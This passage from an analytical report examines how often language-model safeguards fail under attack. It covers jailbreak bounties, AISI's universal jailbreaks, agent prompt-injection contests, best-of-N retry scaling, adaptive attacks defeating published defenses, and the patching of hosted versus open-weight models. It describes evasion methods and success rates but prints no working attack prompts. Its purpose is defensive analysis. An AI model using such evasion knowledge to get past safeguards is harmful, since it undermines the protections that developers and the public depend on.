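Equally strong filters and some luck could therefore explain the two results, but the filters probably differed in strength. By then Anthropic had an improved version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration seems to have used something similar. Participants also learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic did not change the filters during the week, though it could have done so for a product on sale.

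### Newer filters and outside experts

Later tests suggest that much of the prototype's resistance to attack came from its strictness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had crowds try to get answers to eight questions from four systems, all of which refused harmless requests far less often than the prototype. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

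| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One check that sees both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, costlier check on suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

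The first row shows the same design that had withstood the invited bounty, but with settings lenient enough for practical use. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that finding one took 27 hours on average.

The final version has the best rate, but that rate is based on a single find. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement over the third system could easily be chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty's terms between versions, so the rates are not strictly comparable. The improvement in overhead is clearer, as the final version needed about a thirtieth of the first system's computing and refused 0.05% of real queries.

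The zeros in the last column do not prove that a system had no universal jailbreaks. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found some for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools, after the crowd had made 569,000 attempts without finding any. James Anderson raised the same problem with tiger teams in 1972, that a failed search is evidence about the people searching.

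Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI counts a jailbreak only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Getting answers about biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on a leading system released in 2024 and over 7 hours on another released six months later, in 2025. The experts used a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to invent a new attack for the later one.

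The fortyfold increase comes from comparing two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI warns against generalizing from it. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems. Xander Davies of AISI said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that one model took about 5 hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. AISI also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break, and that the developer's investment in defenses mattered more.

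In 2026, AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Two results, six hours in cybersecurity and seven in biology, are too few to show a trend, but any organized attacker with comparable skills could spend that much time. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

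OpenAI pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks on biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ten questions answered without triggering the moderation system, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The following spring, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions, which should be an easier target if the safeguards are equally strong. In July, OpenAI made the program permanent, kept it private, and raised the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

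These prices are weak evidence of how strong the safeguards are. The GPT-5.5 rules put every prompt and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can learn the number of attempts and successes only if OpenAI publishes them. Only the first finder gets the full reward, which discourages later finders from submitting reports that would show how often people rediscover the same jailbreak.

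### Attacks on agents that act

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as those for reading email or changing files. The largest published contest on agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a website run by Gray Swan, a security company, with AISI among the sponsors. Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that participants attacked 22 models, some of them unreleased, in 44 simulated jobs. Each job came with rules. For example, an agent working as a medical clerk was not allowed to show one patient's records to another. An attack succeeded if the agent broke the rule the organizers had chosen. Automated judges made the first decision, and AISI staff could review appeals.

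Gray Swan held a second contest in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues describe. It covered only indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material the agent reads. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
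| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per success | $2.80 | $4.60 |

In the first contest, people got every model to break rules of every kind they targeted. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, compared with 3.4% in the table. Their figure is probably higher because they divide by user sessions, which can include several attempts. On their measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests to the agent 5.7%.

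The prize money per success was much smaller than the roughly $1,200 that Google paid for each Chrome flaw in its early bounties, but the figures aren't comparable, because a Chrome bounty pays for a flaw once, while a contestant could reuse one idea on many models and jobs. In the second contest, a single template with minor changes worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four templates that covered the most scenarios came entirely from one participant. As in software bounties, a few skilled people accounted for much of the result.

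Success rates also varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13. Uneven attention probably doesn't explain the gap, because most models faced similar numbers of attackers and the organizers hid the models' names. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers ran out of ideas during the contest.

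Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, to see how well the attacks carried over from one model to another. One try per job was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of jobs, depending on the model, and ten tries were enough in nearly all jobs for most models. Attacks carried over especially well between models from the same developer. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so new ones would succeed less often.

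Attacks carried over mainly from strong models to weak ones. In the replay of the second contest, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who practises on a weak model that anyone can download will learn little about beating the strongest one. Practising on the strongest model is more useful, and anyone can do so if its developer sells access. Participants sometimes adapted attacks from one model to another during the contest, so these results may overstate how well attacks carry over.

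Dziemian and colleagues think the success rates they measured are higher than real attackers would achieve in a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Participants couldn't, however, adjust an attack within the same conversation after seeing the agent's reply. Gray Swan held further rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has since announced a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

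### Test hours and a billion users

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final filters. A chatbot with a billion weekly users, roughly the scale that the largest have reached, would get about 167 million hours of use a week if each user spent ten minutes on it. If it had the same filters, its users would pass the testers' total in about six seconds.

Hardly any of that use is an attack, so a fairer comparison counts only people who are trying to break the safeguards. The table assumes that they spend an hour a week on it:

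| Share of users who attack | Attack hours per week | Time to match 1,736 test hours | Time to match the invited bounty's 4,720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 17 weeks | 47 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 12 days | 33 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 29 hours | 3.3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 3 hours | 8 hours |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. But even if only one user in a million is an attacker, within two weeks the attackers will have put in more hours than the testers.

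Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but that result is also consistent with attackers finding them often. If attackers as skilled as the testers found one every 580 hours on average, 1,736 hours of testing would still turn up none 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 attack hours a week would produce 17 universal jailbreaks a week. The true rate could be far lower, but the test was too short to establish that. To be 95% confident that 10,000 attack hours a week would produce fewer than one a year, testers would need about 1.6 million hours without a success, 900 times as long as the actual test. At the invited bounty's $20 an hour, that would cost about $31 million. Butler and Finelli had found the same limit with aircraft software.

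An hour of attack by ordinary users is less effective than an hour by the testers, who were more skilled and had a grader to guide them. But users can share what works, so one success may serve thousands of people. The company can close accounts and update the filters, advantages that Anthropic gave up in its open challenge. Attackers are hard to spot, however. If a billion users each send ten queries a week, filters that refuse 0.05% of queries will refuse five million a week, most of them probably from people with no bad intentions.

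The speed of repair therefore matters. Suppose users find universal jailbreaks at the open challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, and each works until the company fixes it. With 10,000 attack hours a week, at least one jailbreak works 93% of the time if repairs take a week, and 32% of the time if they take a day. With 1,000 attack hours a week, the figures are 24% and 4%. These estimates assume the company learns of each jailbreak as soon as somebody finds it, but an attacker who wants to keep using one has reason to hide it.

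## Which assumptions hold for language models, 2023 to 2026

Estimates like these treat a jailbreak as a software flaw, which people find at some steady rate and a fix then removes. Anderson's equivalence theorem needs many independent flaws, random discovery and immediate fixes. He also assumed that a flaw is defined consistently, that fixes don't bring old flaws back, and that searching is equally hard for attackers and defenders. Software meets these conditions only roughly, and language models depart further from several of them. The reason people most often give is that language has no limits, but this explains little of the difference.

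### Too many sentences to test

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Running a trillion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction. Programmers have never tested their software on every possible file either, since even a 1,000-byte file can take about 10^2,408 forms.

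The k/t law assumes that testers try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a larger input space extends the range in which it applies. In a small security kernel, a defender can hope to escape the law by finding the last flaw. Nobody knows how to do that for a language model with billions of parameters, but large operating systems have the same problem.

### Flaws that work some of the time

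A program given the same input usually fails every time or never, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to models from several companies, repeating each one up to 10,000 times in randomly altered form until the model complied. When they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

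A repair is harder to check when a jailbreak works only some of the time. Suppose a company changes its filters and retries a jailbreak that used to work 20% of the time. One refusal is weak evidence that the change worked, because the old system would have refused 80% of the time. The company needs 14 refusals in a row before the chance of getting them from an unchanged system falls below 5%.

Researchers also differ on how much help counts as success. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, while Anthropic's invited bounty required at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Automatic graders also add errors. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand and warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that grading models can be manipulated.

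Researchers can define a flaw consistently within one study if they fix a threshold and keep to it. Studies mostly don't share a definition, so a system with a 5% success rate in one may be weaker than a system with a 20% success rate in another.

### What repeated tries add up to

If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

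1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 0.1%, an attacker has an even chance after 693 tries. The table shows four requests of different difficulty, all facing the same attacker:

| Chance of success per try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries | After 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
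| Average of the four | 19% | 43% | 68% |

As the number of tries grows, the defense against any single request goes quickly from nearly safe to nearly certain to fail. The average failure rate across requests rises slowly, because a tenfold increase in tries defeats the defense against only one more request.

Hughes and colleagues found this slow climb in real models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered tries, and 78% within 10,000. If every request had been equally hard, 41% after 100 tries would imply a p of about 0.5%, and 1,000 tries would have succeeded on more than 99% of the requests.

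They fitted the success rate with a power law,

−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b).

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries cut the left-hand side nearly in half. Extending the curve gives a success rate of 88% after 100,000 tries and 93% after a million. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries on text and predicting the result at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

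Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the slow climb comes from the spread of difficulty across requests. Using the same data, they confirmed that each request's success rate follows 1 − (1 − p)^N. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of requests with a very small p varies as p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B, a small open model, broke the pattern because it complied with every request within the allowed tries, so it had no very hard requests to slow the average's climb.

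This distribution closely resembles the one Brady and colleagues proposed for software bugs. If b were zero, it would be exactly their k/ε, with equal numbers in every tenfold range of rarity. With b at 0.28, each tenfold range holds about half as many requests as the next more common one. Brady and colleagues counted bugs, while Hughes and colleagues counted requests from a fixed list. Still, random retrying is the part of the contest where the software models apply best to language models.

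Researchers disagreed in 2026 about the exact curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives a power law by assuming that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the power law gives way to much faster, exponential growth. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both because any list of requests has a hardest one, and after enough tries to break it, the average failure rate must fall exponentially. The change from a power law to an exponential may then reflect only the length of the list.

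Biroli instead fits a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, much as Bishop and Bloomfield had done for software. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a typical request succeeded on about 1.2% of tries, and a request two standard deviations harder succeeded on about 0.04%. An attacker would need roughly 56 tries for an even chance at the typical request and 1,900 at the harder one. A bell curve has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law, so a developer who extends a power law from a small test will underestimate the success of a persistent attacker. Hughes and colleagues' errors were in the same direction. Biroli tested five small open models, mostly with disturbances that require access to a model's parameters, so the result may not transfer to the largest hosted systems.

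### Forecasting from near misses

Under Butler and Finelli's rule, showing that a program can run for a given number of hours between failures takes about that many hours of testing, because passing a test doesn't show how close the program came to failing. Developers can measure this for a language model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model refused. Developers can often calculate this probability from those the model assigns to its outputs, and otherwise they can estimate it by repeating the query many times.

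Jones and colleagues then studied how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the success probability that one query in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. If one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance, then −log₁₀ Q(n) has dropped from 6 to 4, or by a third. It should drop by another third at each step, to 2.7 at 10,000 queries, 1.8 at 100,000 and 1.2 at a million. The worst query in a million would then succeed about 6.5% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would very probably have shown no failure.

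The method was tested on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures are for the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

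The total risk also depends on the many queries that are each unlikely to work. If query i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is about 63%.

This gives defenders an advantage over ordinary software testing, but a limited one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test queries and later queries came from the same source, and that the simulated attackers didn't adjust to the model's replies. Böhme's estimate for fuzzers has the same weakness. The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated was also only about a thousand times the size of the test, far below the traffic of a popular chatbot.

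### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems appear to settle the contest in the attacker's favor. The best known is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved, in which the bad one has weight α. They assume three things:

- α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behavior rare without removing it.
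- The two components stay distinguishable. Each additional sentence typical of the bad one is, on average, evidence of at least β in its favor, measured on a logarithmic scale.
- The bad component behaves badly after any prompt, with a score no better than some negative number γ, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model to within ε of γ, and its length in sentences need be no more than

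(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Meta's Llama models, ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a required prompt of one to seven sentences. Training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences, which is at most about one and a half. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best behaved, the required prompt grows by the same amount. Instructions the developer places before the conversation help more, because the required prompt grows in proportion to their length.

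The theorem makes the asymmetry claim precise for one safeguard by showing that reducing bad behavior is very different from removing it. It is much less informative about deployed systems, because it assumes that the model's parameters are frozen and that no outside filter reads or stops the conversation. That a real model is a mixture of two components also remains an assumption. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components from a real model, so they trained stand-ins, and they tested traits such as agreeableness instead of dangerous knowledge.

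*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a model and a source of harmful prompts can exist for which no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from ordinary ones. The proof relies on a cryptographic puzzle that nobody can solve quickly. It describes a worst case with a specially constructed model, and it does not rule out filters that do as much computing as the model. Anthropic's newer filters, which read the model's internal activity, may benefit from this because they reuse the model's computation.

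*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies older results about undecidable questions, which no computer can always answer. A guard can block exactly the outputs that break a rule only if a computer could in principle decide, for every output, whether it breaks the rule. Ordinary software faces the same barrier, since no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will misbehave. Undecidability therefore doesn't explain why models would be harder to defend than software. In both cases a guard can stay safe by refusing whatever it can't judge, but the paper also covers the case where safety requires some of the refused answers.

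One experimental claim accompanies these proofs. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) added more and more filtering to a range of open and hosted models and found that harmful output fell, then leveled off above zero. They detected harm with a keyword list, though, so harmless answers containing those words could produce the same floor.

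### Attackers who study the defense

The assumption of random discovery fails most clearly. Random retrying follows the formulas above, but a determined attacker studies the defense and changes approach. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

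| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings around text (two methods) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

The fixed attacks were lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models. A developer who trains a model against such a list and then tests it on similar prompts has mainly measured whether the model memorized the list.

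A much smaller experiment, *Antares-Smaug* (2026), shows that having more options can by itself help the attacker. One method of cleaning the input lowered attack success by 22% when the attacker had one randomly chosen attack string per item, but by only 3% when the attacker could use whichever of 34 strings worked best. Another method held up better, with reductions of 43% and 38%. The simulated attacker chose only among existing strings.

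People were still better than machines at adapting. On a subset of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while a crowd of more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results show that the 12 defenses can fail, but not how much effort an attacker needs to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests let them see a detector's confidence score. Most of the defenses were research prototypes, so the results don't contradict the evidence from the thousands of hours people spent attacking Anthropic's filters. They suggest that a claim of near-zero success against a fixed list of attacks deserves very little weight.

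### Families of attacks and partial repairs

Jailbreaks come in families, like the contest templates that worked across many tasks and models, so they don't seem to be independent flaws that each need a separate fix. If the jailbreaks in a family rely on the same idea, one repair might block them all.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which analyzes a game where the defender commits first and the attacker responds, gives the arithmetic. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing turns up one at random, and a fix closes only that attack. The wait for a new one lengthens as fewer remain, and fixing them all takes on average

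N·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

rounds. For 1,000 attacks, this comes to about 7,500. The model also allows for "patch regions", meaning families of attacks that one repair closes. If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten equal families, ten repairs are enough and the average drops to about 29 rounds.

That gain depends on repairs closing whole families. If each repair closes only nine-tenths of the attacks left in its family, a family of 100 shrinks to ten, then to one, then to none, and the last attack in each family is as hard to find as before. Closing everything now takes about 3,000 rounds. Until then, each tenfold increase in testing finds about one new attack per family, or ten in all, which is the k/t pattern with k at about 4.3. If each repair closes only half of the attacks left, k rises to about 14. So the k/t law still applies when repairs are partial, even if the attacks share a few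 causes. The value of k then depends on how well repairs generalize and how many flaws the developer started with.

The evidence is mixed on whether defenses trained on known attacks generalize to new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that three such defenses gave little protection against new attacks. In earlier work on image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against that kind of attack.

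*Rapid Response* (2024) reported more encouraging results. It tested ways of repairing defenses after observing a few examples of a jailbreak, by having a model write variations of the examples and then adapting the defenses to them. Retraining a filter on these variations reduced attack success the most, worked best on unseen variants, and had the least effect on harmless requests. But the unseen attacks were variants of strategies the filter had been trained on, and no attackers adapted to the repairs.

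Software repairs are often partial too. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing real programs. The attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code, though these rounds came from continuing sessions and aren't independent trials. After the defender had stopped the original attack, at least one other tested attack still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). Partial repair therefore separates programs from models only in degree.

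Side effects are a bigger difference between patching software and fixing a language model. A programmer who adds a missing check to one function usually leaves the rest of the program alone, but retraining a model changes parameters that also produce its other answers. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed jailbreaks of particular models as repair targets, so researchers can test whether a change to a model's internal activity removes the harmful answer and how it affects related answers. Widening a filter is less disruptive, but it blocks more requests from honest users. The assumption that fixes add no flaws holds for a language model only if these refusals don't count as flaws.

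### Training, filters, monitoring and bans

When a company combines safeguards, an attacker has to get past the model's training, the filter on the question and the filter on the answer in a single attempt. If the same attempts tend to defeat all three, together they protect only as well as the strongest one, which is Varian's best-shot rule. If they fail separately, they protect better than that. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and could still get past them, so similar filters probably add little to one another.

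The weakest-link rule applies to the attacker's choice of target. Attackers can pick a less protected subject, as in AISI's tests, or another company's model. If five companies' models could all help with the same harmful task and any of them would serve the attacker, the least protected model determines how hard it is to get that help, however much the other four companies spend on safeguards.

Monitoring covers an attacker's whole series of attempts, and someone who needs 693 tries for an even chance of success will usually fail hundreds of times first. *LaCache* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that store and reuse a model's answers, notes that an attacker who needs around a hundred candidates is far easier to detect with ordinary checks on request rates and duplicates. Monitoring is closer to total effort, since failed attempts by anyone add to what the company knows. It helps least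 against an attacker whose approach works on the first or second try.

Bans limit the number of tries per account. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker succeeds with about 2% of accounts before they are closed, and needs 35 accounts for an even chance of success. Those accounts make about 690 tries, roughly as many as the attacker would need without bans. In this example, bans only add the price of 35 accounts to the attack. That may be a serious obstacle if opening an account requires proof of identity, but it is trivial if an email address is enough.

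Another safeguard for agents is to limit what they may do. If a separate program blocks any payment above $100 that a person hasn't approved, no prompt can override that rule. Such a check can be small, like the kernel that Schell and James Anderson wanted, and the older models of software security apply to it directly. It doesn't help when the text of the answer is itself harmful.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

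Most people use language models that run on the developer's computers. The developer can change a hosted model's filters for every user at once, without customers installing anything. Hosted models therefore come closer than most software to Anderson's condition that someone fixes a flaw as soon as anyone finds it. The remaining delay is the time it takes to notice a jailbreak. The developer also needn't publish the fix, so attackers don't get the warning that a published fix gives them in open source projects.

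*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) examines how much a short delay matters, using an imaginary developer that repairs jailbreaks every 24 hours. Somebody planning serious harm spends most of the time on other work and may need only a few answers a day, so a universal jailbreak might yield only a few answers before it stops working. A tester with the same jailbreak could collect every answer in an afternoon, so the developer has to adjust its tests to account for the difference. An attacker who expects the repair could also ask many questions on the first day, but this works less well if later questions depend on how earlier steps turned out.

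The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but can't recall the copies people already have. If the person running a copy wants a harmful answer, they can decline the update, leave out the filters and ignore any monitoring. The only safeguard left is the model's training, and they can retrain the model.

The assumption of equal search difficulty does not hold for a hosted model, because the developer can see the parameters and the traffic while outsiders see only the answers. In Anderson's terms, λ favors the defender. But seeing the parameters has so far helped attackers less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks using the parameters were still unreliable, and generally recommended attacks that work on the text alone. Knowing how a defense worked was more useful. Against MELON, which checks an agent's actions by running it a second time, attacks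 succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

A hosted model's main protection may therefore be the limit on tries. If a request gets through once in 100,000 tries on average, an attacker needs about 69,000 tries for an even chance of success. That many similar failures should attract attention on a company's servers, but nobody sees them when the attacker runs the model on their own computer, where each try takes only electricity and time.

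Anderson's theorem fails for jailbreaks of open-weight models because developers can't apply what they learn to copies already in circulation. Outside researchers who study the parameters may find weaknesses that the developer missed, but this can improve only the next model. Attackers can go on searching the released copies for years, with tools that didn't exist when the developer released the model.

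Prompt injection is different, because the person running the model is the intended victim. A company that uses an open-weight model to read its email wants the repaired version and will install it when it can. Patching an open-weight model here works much as it does for ordinary software, with the same delays between the fix and its installation.
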